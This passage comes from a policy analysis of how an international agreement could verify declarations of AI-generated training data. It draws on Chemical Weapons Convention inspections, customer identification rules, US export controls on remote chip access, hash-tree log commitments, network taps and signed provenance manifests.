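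If routine visits cannot settle a suspicion, any member state can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice, and the team can stay for 84 hours. According to the UK government's guide, no state has ever initiated or received one. The OPCW also recorded no request in 2024. In March 2026, with allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan before the organisation, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported that no state had made a sufficiently substantiated request for further action and that OPCW staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

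No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain and some other countries have held practice inspections, so the procedure is workable, but a state that requests a real one has to accuse another government in public and risk finding nothing. An AI verifier that could investigate only after such an accusation might also go unused.

### A similar scheme for generated text

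The Convention's parts translate fairly directly to AI output reporting. The thresholds in the table's second column are invented, based on the token volumes discussed earlier.

| In the Convention | For generated text |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nearly all production | Teachers that the parties consider dangerous to copy: the provider declares every job in advance |
| Schedule 2: low thresholds | The most capable teachers in general use: declaration from 5 billion tokens, inspection from 50 billion |
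| Schedule 3: high thresholds | Weaker listed teachers: declaration from 500 billion tokens, inspection from 5 trillion |
| Other organic chemicals: sites that could make something worse | Data centres that could generate at this scale, whichever models they run: name, address and a range for the year's output |
| Lower limit for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine | Lower limit for output that includes worked reasoning |
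| Exemption for explosives and hydrocarbons | Exemption for sites that only translate or transcribe |
| Broad production ranges | 5 to 50 billion tokens, 50 to 500 billion, above 500 billion |
| Random inspection of sites | Random selection of jobs, whose logs inspectors then examine |

The tutoring company's 40 billion tokens would come under the second row if its teacher model was among the most capable in general use. The provider would declare the job in the lowest range and no inspection would follow, which seems about right for one maths dataset. Declaring ranges would keep a provider's exact sales private, but a large false declaration could still be detected because the data centre's chip-hours would not fit the declared range.

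The Convention's annual reporting would be far too slow for AI generation. The provider in the invented form finished its job on 9 March, so under the Convention's timetable its report would be due at the end of the following March. The student model takes little more than a day to train and could have been in use for a year by then. Providers would have to declare each job within days of finishing it, or before starting it if they use one of the most dangerous teacher models.

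Reporting job by job would also avoid the Convention's worst problem with matching declarations. If the provider and the customer each filed a declaration under the same job number, the verifier could compare the two directly, as the OPCW can with Schedule 1 transfers. Token counts should be easier to match than tonnes of solvent, because both sides can take the figure from the same bill. Both declarations should give the number of tokens generated, since the customer's count drops once it filters the text.

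The yearly cap on inspections would suit computing badly. It spreads inspections across many countries with chemical industries, whereas an agreement led by the United States and China would mostly concern those two. If one of them declared 40 large data centres, the Convention's formula would allow five visits a year. The drafters could remove the cap or apply it only to small countries. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would already require chip owners to keep large groups of chips in monitored facilities, so a verifier with permanent access would not need to ration its visits.

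The exemption is hard to copy for data centres. A refinery does one thing for decades and takes money and time to convert, but a data centre can switch from translating documents to writing mathematical proofs within a day, on the same chips. Exempting types of site would therefore let operators hide reportable generation there. Exempting particular small models, such as the one that rewrote web pages for Nvidia, would be safer.

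Drawing up the list of teacher models would be the hardest part politically, and keeping it current might be harder still. Sarin's properties never change, and the schedules can define whole families of agents by molecular structure, so a chemist can tell whether a new compound belongs. Nobody can determine a model's abilities from its parameters in that way. New models also arrive every few weeks, and a provider can slightly alter one with further training and rename it. The Convention's members first added agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, and a list of teacher models updated that slowly would be useless within months.

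The Convention's schedules determine what companies must report, but its ban covers any toxic chemical used to harm people, including those the schedules omit. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from epibatidine, a frog toxin that no schedule lists. The Director-General replied that any such use of a toxic chemical counts as use of a chemical weapon. An AI agreement could likewise require reports for a list of teacher models and apply its limits on training even when an unlisted model supplied the data.

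### Copies, hidden work and missing residue

A tonne of a chemical can be in only one place. If a plant makes 100 tonnes, sells 60 and uses 30, then 10 should remain in its tanks, and an inspector can check. For the same reason, an exporter's figures can be compared with an importer's. Generated text cannot be accounted for this way because it can be copied. If a tutoring company downloads 40 billion tokens, the provider still has them, and making ten more copies would change neither company's records. A declaration can show how much text a model generated, but not how many copies exist or who holds them.

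Chip time can be accounted for much like a chemical, because a processor that spends an hour generating text cannot spend that hour on something else. A verifier could add up the hours that a data centre's chips were available and subtract the hours its operator attributes to chat, training, generation and idleness. The operator would need to explain any large remainder. This balance is less precise than a chemical one because the operator must also estimate how efficiently the chips ran, but chip time cannot be copied.

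Chemical plants are also easier to find than AI generation jobs. They need tanks, pipes, deliveries and waste treatment, all of which a secret plant has to hide. Large data centres are conspicuous too, but the jobs running inside them are not, and small jobs need very little hardware. Within the Convention's 120 hours of notice, 92 H100s could generate all of the tutoring company's text and be back to answering customers' questions before the inspectors arrived.

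Copying the Convention's managed access rules unchanged would make AI declarations harder to verify. A chemical company can protect its secrets by logging off its computers, and an inspector can still examine its reactors. In a data centre, the inspector needs to examine the computers themselves and would learn almost nothing without access to them. The Convention's yes-or-no chemical analysis is a better model, because a similar tool could show whether a log matches its declaration without displaying the customer's text.

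The Convention's greatest advantage is physical evidence. When Syria joined in 2013 it declared its weapons programme, and OPCW staff have since raised 26 issues with that declaration, only seven of which are resolved. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility and activities involving six warfare agents that it had left out. After the Assad government fell, inspectors began visiting undeclared sites, and a sample from one tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products.

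Some evidence may survive an attempt to remove it. The OPCW describes a visit in January 2026 to a military base near Aleppo, where inspectors expected to find 75 undeclared gas cylinders. The cylinders had been removed a month earlier, and Syrian officials reported that a scrapyard had destroyed them. The inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw parts that may have come from the cylinders. At the base, they sampled 14 storage containers that were already empty.

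Generated text gives inspectors much less evidence than chemicals do. A worked algebra solution is not banned in itself, and without a watermark from the teacher model, a sample cannot reliably show which model wrote it. Once an operator has overwritten the disks, no residue remains for a laboratory to analyze. Advance notice of an inspection is therefore far more damaging to an AI verifier than to the OPCW. The provider would have to submit its commitment, a fingerprint of the job's log, on the day the job ends, and keep the log for as long as inspectors might want to check it.

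## Identifying the customer behind a generation job

The tutoring company could buy its dataset through ten shell companies, each taking 4 billion tokens, and stay below even a 5-billion-token threshold. A volume total is therefore reliable only if the provider knows who is behind each account. Banks have long had to identify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and since 2021 American officials have tried to apply similar rules to cloud computing. Those efforts focused on hackers, training runs and rented chips, so the rules would need several additions to support a duty to report generation.

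### From an account to an owner

A provider starts with what the customer enters when opening an account. Seferis and Fist list what cloud companies already hold: names, billing addresses, credit card data, IP addresses, times of access, device identifiers and language settings. For a business like the tutoring company, the provider would also want a registration number. It can then look up the company in Sweden's public register, confirm that payments come from a bank account in the company's name, and ask the employee who opened the account for identification.

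These checks establish that the company exists. To learn who controls it, the provider has to find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or run it, even through other companies. American banks must ask a company customer to name everyone who owns at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly, and one person who manages it. Suppose an investor owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the tutoring company. The investor indirectly owns 24% of the tutoring company (60% of 40%), so the bank's form need not list that stake. Five relatives who each own 20% could also be left off. A bank may also accept the customer's answers unless it has reason to doubt them.

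Sellers of AI chips have had similar trouble. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reports that Nvidia supplies two Californian companies with links to Chinese parents, one of which changed its name after its parent was blacklisted. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to trace a web of companies between another large customer and past Chinese state investment. These customers were major buyers of an export-controlled product, and a customer spending $200,000 to generate algebra data would attract much less scrutiny.

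US rules use several tests of ownership. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. It then suspended the change, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

To total a customer's volume, a provider only has to establish whether two accounts have the same owner. This is simpler than an export control check, which has to establish whether an owner is on a list or in a particular country. The provider could keep a list of each customer's owners and search for matches. A low cut-off for ownership share, say 10%, would connect more shell companies, but it would also connect unrelated firms that share an investment fund as an owner. Where the owners' names differ, the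 provider can use other evidence, such as one bank card paying for several accounts or forty accounts sending maths problems in an identical format.

### The proposal of January 2024

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 out of concern about hackers who rented American servers. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Department asked for comments that September but published no proposal for more than two years. In the meantime, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, under which cloud companies would also have to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

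On 29 January 2024 the Department combined the two in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal would require each American provider to have a customer identification programme, which Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, compares to those banks have run for years. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that providers would keep track of every customer's identity but verify only the foreign ones. They would also have to make sure that foreign resellers ran the same kind of programme. Reports on large AI models would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or prohibit dealings with particular foreign customers.

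The reporting duty would not have covered the tutoring company. Until the Department set its own criteria, Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about 2,500 times what the company's teacher model uses to generate its dataset. Even a larger job would not have triggered a report, because generating a dataset is not training.

Industry groups opposed the plan. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the plan would be ineffective, put customers' privacy at risk and make American cloud companies less competitive. SIIA (2024), a software trade body, raised similar doubts in a letter on behalf of several associations and asked the Department to consider the AI reports separately.

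Their doubts about effectiveness apply more to hacking than to generation. A hacker may need one server for one afternoon and can pay with a stolen card. Generating tens of billions of tokens with a strong model costs six figures, and payments of that size leave a trail. The competitive objection also weakens under an international agreement, because customers gain nothing by moving to a foreign provider that runs the same checks, though it still applies to countries outside the agreement.

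Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the instruction to collect reports on AI training, but left his own 2021 order in place. The Commerce Department appears neither to have finalised the 2024 proposal nor to have formally withdrawn it. The proposal is best described as pending, and American cloud companies have no duty to follow it.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

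While that proposal sat idle, the US government turned to a different weakness in its export controls. They restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the renting of the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed by the Bureau in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside export controls. A Chinese developer could therefore legally use American chips in, for instance, a Malaysian data centre. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer whose ownership Ganguly traced, is suspected of selling such access from Singapore.

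The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives certain customers a significant volume of computing power. The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The Bureau decides each application on its merits.

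A data centre abroad that takes on such customers after the sale also needs a licence. One that already served them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Chips for commercial recommender systems, such as systems that choose products in an online shop, need no licence under this control.

Providers must therefore establish where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and the Bureau expects "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned. They must also know how much computing power the customer can access and, to use the exemption, what the customer does with it. Claiming ignorance is risky because "knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable.

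Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted within one data centre or across several that are linked and operate as one. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s.

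That threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how much the customer does with them over time. A data centre whose only Chinese customer rented 750 H100s would stay below it. If the tutoring company's job takes 11,000 chip-hours, as estimated, those chips could generate all 40 billion tokens in about 15 hours and almost 2 trillion in a month. Generation would also be easier to keep below the threshold than training, because a customer can split it among several unlinked data centres.

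The rule also does not give the Bureau a regular record of customers. An operator that stays below the threshold, or serves only customers from other countries, has nothing to submit under this control. A separate January 2026 measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), goes further for some chip sales to China. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give the Bureau a list of the intended remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia, and confirm that customer checks are in place. This list would help a verifier connect accounts, but it covers only expected users and does not record what they generate.

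Companies can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as worth contesting.

### What providers can already observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what a cloud company could tell a regulator. Heim and colleagues want providers to act as record keepers, and they compare this role to that of airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it. Providers already collect most of the necessary data to bill customers and run their machines. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could probably use this data to tell whether a customer was training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work used. The provider could not tell what data a customer trained on without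 looking at the customer's code and files.

They also suggest keeping records on American customers that use computing power at the frontier of AI, whereas the 2024 proposal would have verified only foreign customers. A generation rule would also need to cover American customers, since a shell company can be set up in the United States as easily as in Singapore. They would not let a company avoid its duties by calling its own use internal, so a provider that generates a dataset for itself should be listed as the customer on the declaration form.

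Seferis and Fist use such records to test for split-up training runs. Their method first compares each piece of work with limits on total computing, speed, and the rate at which its servers exchange data. Work above all three limits counts as training, and work above any one of them counts as potential training. The method then groups suspicious work by customer identity and adds up the pieces that ran one after another. It also adds up pieces that ran side by side if they exchanged a lot of data. If a total is too high, the method flags the customer for inspection.

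Seferis and Fist give a good reason why disguising a training run should fail. A customer can add fake activity to make the run look like something else, but this never reduces the computing, speed or data traffic the run needs. They argue scenario by scenario and report no experiments, so the error rate on real cloud traffic is unknown. They accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. Generation has many more buyers, so inspecting every false alarm would soon become expensive.

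The tutoring company's job would pass the first stage unnoticed. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for a single piece of work when the legal threshold is 10^26, which is enough for the company's teacher model to generate a trillion tokens. They would set the speed limit so that reaching 10^26 FLOP takes three years, the delay they aim for. That works out to about 10^18 FLOP per second, more than twice what the company needs to finish in a day. The job's traffic between servers could also stay low.

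They admit their approach fails in one case, a training method whose parts barely need to communicate. They consider this method unproven for frontier models, but the parts of a generation job never need to communicate much. A version of their approach for generation would have to drop the data-exchange test and rely on the customer's running total, whether or not the jobs appear connected.

The simpler test depends even more on knowing the customer. Seferis and Fist start from the customer's identity and assume that providers can supply it reliably.

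### Customers who buy text instead of chips

The tutoring company sends prompts to the provider's model through an API, a connection that lets its software call the model, and receives text without renting any chips. Heim and colleagues exclude access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they think the same tools could help if governments wanted to regulate such access. The summary of the November 2026 rule also refers to supplying computing power and does not mention text. A lawyer could argue that an API customer receives computing power indirectly, which the rule covers. But the provider serves many customers on the same chips, so someone would have to work out each customer's share.

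Output volume is easier to measure for API sales than for chip rentals, because an API seller's bills already show the tokens, while a company that rents out chips knows only the hours. But many model companies rent their chips, and their cloud provider sees only the model company as its customer. The duty to identify customers would therefore have to fall on whoever sells the model's output. That duty would not reach a customer that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware, because no one sells it the output.

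The table sets the two American schemes beside what a generation rule would need.

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 | Generation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | Whoever sells a model's output |
| Which customers | Foreign ones | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country | All, including the provider itself |
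| Trigger | Training a large AI model | Access to about 760 H100s | Tokens bought over twelve months, with limits that depend on the teacher |
| Result | Report to the Secretary of Commerce | Licence application | Declaration to a national authority, then the verifier |
| Status | Pending | In force | No such rule |

Most people who use a chat service will never come near the threshold, so a full ownership check on every account would be excessive. Providers could ask for basic details at the start and investigate ownership only when a customer reaches, say, 1 billion tokens in a year. At the invented price of $5 per million tokens, that customer would have spent $5,000. The tutoring company would pass this point long before its job was finished, and the provider could pause the account until the paperwork arrived. To keep each account under 1 billion tokens, the company would need more than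 40 accounts, each with its own plausible name and means of payment, which is possible but much harder than opening ten.

Model companies already have commercial reasons to look into their customers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American AI companies and the government clamping down at the same time on the tactics that Chinese developers have used to build their models. But the American companies want to keep out competitors, and they may be less eager to report a good customer.

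The national authority would also need to recognise the same customer in different providers' reports. The customer codes that Seferis and Fist propose would work only if every provider used the same code for the same company. Companies that trade securities already use a shared code of this kind, the 20-character legal entity identifier. A declaration could include the codes of the customer and its ultimate parent, and the authority could keep the key that links the codes to names. Companies without a code would have to obtain one before their first large job.

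### Resellers

A provider can identify a reseller thoroughly and still know nothing about the people who receive the text. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for the identity checks their foreign resellers perform. A rule on generation jobs could do the same and also require resellers to declare their own large customers.

The provider could then check the reseller's figures against its own bills. Suppose the reporting threshold is 5 billion tokens, and the provider sells 300 billion tokens to a reseller in a year. If the reseller declares three large customers that received 80 billion between them, the other 220 billion must have gone to customers below the threshold. Spread over 20,000 customers, that averages 11 million tokens each, which looks like ordinary app use. Spread over 50, it averages 4.4 billion, which is suspiciously close to the threshold.

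A dishonest reseller could invent the 20,000 users. The verifier might catch this by asking for the records of a few dozen users at random and contacting those users, but only where it has the authority to ask. Some resellers will be in countries outside the agreement, and some will sell to further resellers. A default rule would cover these cases without inspections abroad. Unless a reseller identifies its customers and declares the large ones, the provider would treat everything the reseller buys as one customer's job and declare the total.

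## Logging what was generated and where it is stored

A provider that knows who is behind an account can total that customer's tokens, but a verifier who doubts the total needs more detailed records. The provider could create them by writing a log entry for each request as the model answers it. The tutoring company's job would produce 8 million entries of a few hundred bytes each, so the log would take up 2 or 3 gigabytes, compared with about 160 gigabytes for the generated text.

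### What an entry contains

The table shows an invented entry for one of the company's worked solutions.

| Field | Invented entry | What providers already keep |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 March, 14:02:11 to 14:03:40 | Usage totals by time period |
| Model | Teacher T, version 4, fingerprint of the parameter file | Model name |
| Hardware | Eight H100s in Oregon, with software versions | Not part of billing data |
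| Tokens | 310 read, 5,100 written | Yes, for billing |
| Prompt and output | A fingerprint of each | The text itself, usually for a limited time |
| Customer | Code for Customer C | Account, project and user |
| Destination | Storage address for the results | Yes, for some batch jobs |

OpenAI's *Usage*, a technical reference for developers, shows how detailed usage records already are. They include the number of tokens read, tokens written and requests. Customers can break these figures down by model, project and user, and can separate out batch jobs, in which a customer submits many prompts together and collects the answers later.

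A fingerprint of the parameter file tells a verifier exactly which version of a model ran, which the model's name can't do because a provider can change the parameters behind it. The hardware details matter if the verifier later wants to rerun a request and compare the results. Naci Cankaya of MIRI lists what this requires in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft on checking how rival states use AI chips. The verifier needs the chip type, the exact parameters and their number format, the software versions, the way the chips divided the work, and the number of requests they processed together at each step. Only the last of these changes while the model is running, so the provider could record the others once per job. Baker and colleagues would also record the random seed, the starting number for the software's random choices between possible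 next tokens.

Batch jobs make it easy to record where output is stored. According to the Amazon Web Services reference page *ModelInvocationJobS3OutputDataConfig*, a customer must enter a storage address for a batch job's results and can also name the account that owns the storage.

### How long providers keep the text

Providers handle billing records separately from the text of prompts and answers. OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law or a safety concern requires longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days as the standard limit for API text. If Anthropic's classifiers flag content as breaking its rules, the company keeps the content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a retention period of 55 days for the Gemini API.

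Some customers can stop a provider from keeping any text. OpenAI offers "zero data retention" to customers it approves, but batch jobs don't qualify, and their files remain until somebody deletes them. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that stops Amazon's Bedrock service from writing prompts or answers to durable storage.

For the strongest models, however, providers have begun to require retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum for models such as Claude Fable 5.2, with a temporary exception for eligible customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. A customer collecting training data is also visible only across many requests, since no single algebra solution looks unusual.

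A thirty-day retention period is still too short for a verifier. The tutoring company's job ends on 9 March, so its provider could delete the text by 8 April and keep only the totals. An inspector who became suspicious in June could not check the fingerprints of the prompts and answers, because the text would be gone.

Keeping the text of declared jobs for longer would cost little. At the disk prices Baker and colleagues use, storing the tutoring company's 160 gigabytes would cost about 60 cents a month, while generating that text cost $200,000. They also suggest that the verifier could choose records from a list of fingerprints, so that the provider stores only that sample, or that customers could keep their own records and submit them on request.

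AI companies are already developing storage that customers control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that leaves text on the customer's infrastructure while automated software looks for misuse. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. A verifier could use a similar arrangement to check declarations, but a customer with something to hide could delete the text. The rule would therefore need to treat a missing record as a failed check, as Cankaya's design does.

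### Fixing the log with a daily commitment

Anthropic says it records every time staff access retained conversations, in a log the reviewers cannot alter. The commitment on the tutoring company's form has to bind the provider itself, and it does so without giving the verifier the log.

Commitments rely on a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint, or hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to find two files that share one.

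A large service might produce a billion log entries a day, so instead of sending the verifier a hash of each one, the provider can use a hash tree to combine the hashes into one. The provider hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single top hash remains. It sends the top hash to the verifier each day and keeps everything else.

A toy version is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the log for 5 March has four entries, each containing only the number of tokens written. The "hash" of a number is its remainder after division by 97. To combine two hashes, the provider writes them side by side, so 47 and 65 become 4765, and takes the remainder again. In the last column, the provider has secretly changed the third entry from 5,100 tokens to 500.

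| Step | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 4800 → 47 | 4800 → 47 |
| Entry 2 | 5400 → 65 | 5400 → 65 |
| Entry 3 | 5100 → 56 | 500 → 15 |
| Entry 4 | 4900 → 50 | 4900 → 50 |
| Entries 1 and 2 together | 4765 → 12 | 4765 → 12 |
| Entries 3 and 4 together | 5650 → 24 | 1550 → 95 |
| Top hash | 1224 → 60 | 1295 → 34 |

The verifier received 60 on 5 March. If the provider later produces the altered log, the verifier calculates 34 and knows that something in the log has changed.

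The verifier can also check entry 3 without seeing the other entries. The provider supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4 (50) and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2 (12). From these the verifier calculates the hash of entry 3 (56), then the combined hash of entries 3 and 4 (24), then the root hash (60). In a log with a billion entries, the same check needs only 30 supplied hashes, totaling less than a kilobyte.

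Remainders are too weak for real use. The number 250 also leaves a remainder of 56, so a provider could replace 5,100 tokens with 250 and the top hash would still be 60. With SHA-256, no known computer could find a substitute like this.

Even a strong hash can reveal an entry whose contents are easy to guess. A verifier could hash every plausible combination of customer and token count until one matched. To prevent this, the provider adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it has to show that entry.

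A provider that submits the top hash every day has less time to tamper with the log. On the tutoring company's form, the provider submits one commitment on 9 March, so it has six days to rewrite the entries for 3 March. Each day's tree can also include the previous day's top hash, which links the days. If two rival states both receive the hashes, they should compare them, because a provider could otherwise keep a different log for each.

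A matching top hash proves that an entry has not changed since the provider handed over the commitment, but not that the entry was true or that the provider recorded every job. If the provider had written 500 tokens in the third entry on 5 March, the top hash would have been 34 from the start and every later check would succeed. A fifth answer left out of the log would not affect the top hash.

Customers can help detect missing entries. The provider could give the tutoring company a receipt for each answer, with the hashes that connect the answer to that day's top hash. An honest customer could then check that the log included its job. But a customer working with the provider to hide a job would have no reason to report that it was missing.

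### Recording what the machines send

To address missing entries, Cankaya's design supplements the provider's log with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The taps are placed on the connections to groups of AI chips, which can be as small as a few hundred chips. They hash everything that crosses the connection, whether or not the provider logs it, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The provider can check that the taps send nothing else.

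The provider keeps the original data and can add a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request. This lets the verifier tie a run of the model to a group of chips and a time. The taps do not send timestamps, because someone could hide data in the last digits. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

In the toy example, the answer missing from the log would still have crossed the cable and produced hashes. The provider would have to account for those hashes if the verifier asked. If inspectors examined the original data in a sealed computing room, the provider could not pass the answer off as something else. Re-running the request there would also show whether the declared model wrote the answer.

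The design requires nearly all the traffic leaving the chips to be explainable, including file transfers and maintenance sessions. Cankaya asks readers how feasible that is. The design also requires guards, inspected cabling and defences against hidden radio signals. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. Similar taps already record traffic at stock exchanges, but nobody has built the complete system. It would be useful only in monitored data centres, so it could not show what a customer does with a dataset after downloading it.

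### Where the outputs go

The provider usually knows where its outputs go first. In an ordinary API request, it returns the answer to the network address that sent the prompt. In a batch job on Bedrock, it writes the results to the storage the customer named. It has no record of later copies, which are quick to make. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the tutoring company could send all 160 gigabytes to another server in about 21 minutes. Baker and colleagues say that datasets have a small physical footprint and AI chips a relatively large one, which is why verification proposals concentrate on chips.

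One option is to make the customer, here the tutoring company, keep a register of every copy of the dataset, with its location, the person responsible, the date it arrived and any deletion. An inspector could visit the server in Sweden and check that the listed copy was there.

The hash tree would help with this check even after the company had thrown away three quarters of the text, because the inspector could pick any remaining answer and use its receipt to confirm that it came from the declared job. This fails if the company has edited the answer, since an ordinary hash matches only identical text. A fingerprint made from many short overlapping pieces of text can still match after small edits. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* mentions making "anonymized shingles" from prompts and responses to look for abuse, and "shingles" usually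 refers to such pieces.

A register cannot prove that it lists every copy. Its main value is legal. If an inspector or whistleblower finds a copy the company left out, the omission is a violation, and nobody has to prove what the company intended to do with the data.

Holding generated data only in declared storage would give the verifier much stronger evidence. The tutoring company would leave its dataset in a monitored data centre and train its student model there. Any large export over the network would have to pass through a tap. Cankaya thinks defences could plausibly keep hidden channels, such as radio signals, below a kilobit per second. At that speed, smuggling out 160 gigabytes would take about 40 years. Someone could still carry a disk out, so the site would need to control who enters and what they touch.

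This would be a heavy burden for an ordinary software company, which would lose the use of its own servers and have to trust the site with its product plans. It makes more sense for data from the few teacher models that an agreement treats as dangerous to copy. For most other jobs above the reporting threshold, a register is probably the most that customers would accept.

Requiring companies to give notice before they transfer or delete a dataset could support either arrangement. A company would tell the authority a few days before sending the dataset to a partner, and the partner would confirm its arrival under the same job number. The authority could inspect the dataset before it moved or add the partner to the register. The requirement should cover only declared jobs, because providers delete huge numbers of ordinary prompts and answers every day. Providers would have to stop automatic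 30-day deletion for declared jobs.

A verifier could confirm some deletions directly. Cankaya describes a method in which the verifier fills a machine's memory and disks with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for the old dataset. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of machines and hours for their built-in disks. The test works only on machines the verifier knows about, so a customer could pass it after copying the dataset to a portable drive.

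## Provenance records and disclosure by developers who train on generated data

A register of copies works only while the customer keeps it up to date, whereas a provenance record would travel with the dataset. Governments can also ask developers what data they trained on, as the European Union has done since August 2025.

### A signed manifest

A manifest is a small file that describes a larger set of files. For the tutoring company's dataset, the provider would state in the manifest that teacher T, version 4, generated 40 billion tokens between 3 and 9 March for Customer C. It would also list the fingerprint of T's parameter file, the job number from the declaration, and any parent datasets, here the company's own collection of one million maths problems. Finally, the provider would include a top hash, calculated from all 8 million answers in the same way as the daily commitment for its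 log.

The provider then signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the token count has changed. A certificate from a body that both sides trust links the public key to the provider's name. The signature proves that the provider made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. A provider could sign a manifest that names a weaker teacher than the one it used.

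A manifest is also easy to remove. The customer can delete it and pass on only the answers, which would then have no record, like most of the text developers collect from the web. An agreement could hardly ban training on unrecorded text, because that would rule out most training data. But it could prohibit removing a manifest and require developers to explain where they got any large dataset they bought or commissioned.

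### Filtering, merging and translation

Developers usually change a dataset before they train on it. Whoever makes a change would sign a new manifest that refers to the earlier one by its hash.

Filtering does little damage to the provenance record. The tutoring company keeps 2 million of its 8 million answers, and its new manifest would list the provider's manifest as the parent and 10 billion tokens as the size. An inspector can check the kept answers against the provider's hash tree. If 1% of them came from somewhere else, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would still not know what happened to the other 6 million answers.

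Merging datasets makes the record longer. Suppose the company combines its 10 billion tokens with 15 billion from a public dataset and sells the mixture. The new manifest lists two parents, with shares of 40% and 60%. If the public dataset resembles UltraFeedback, it brings in text from 17 models. After a few more mergers the record could name hundreds, and negotiators would want to leave out small contributions. A 5% cut-off for each parent dataset would let a developer hide a teacher by spreading its output over several datasets of 2% each, so the cut-off should apply to each teacher's total share.

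Translating or rewriting generated text changes its hashes, so they no longer link it to its source. If a small model translates teacher T's answers into Swedish, the translator wrote the final text, but the reasoning still comes from T. The manifest should name both models and what each contributed, because if it named only the latest model, a developer could conceal any teacher by having another model translate its output. The inspector could test the claim by translating a sample again with the same model and settings. If the company paraphrased the text with a model it didn't record, the inspector can't run this test, and only a watermark might still identify the teacher.

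### Existing standards

The best-known standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. A C2PA manifest contains a hash of the file, a signature, and statements about the file, such as which tool made it. When someone edits the file in compatible software, the new manifest lists the old file as an "ingredient". Datasets need the same kind of record, linking each version to the one it came from.

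Companies mostly use C2PA for images, video and audio. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, OpenAI uses C2PA alongside a watermark called SynthID, has extended both to audio and plans to add text as the standards mature. C2PA also suits a photograph better than a text corpus because developers split files into documents, shuffle them and convert them to token numbers before training. A record attached to the original file is lost in this process unless the software keeps a reference for every document.

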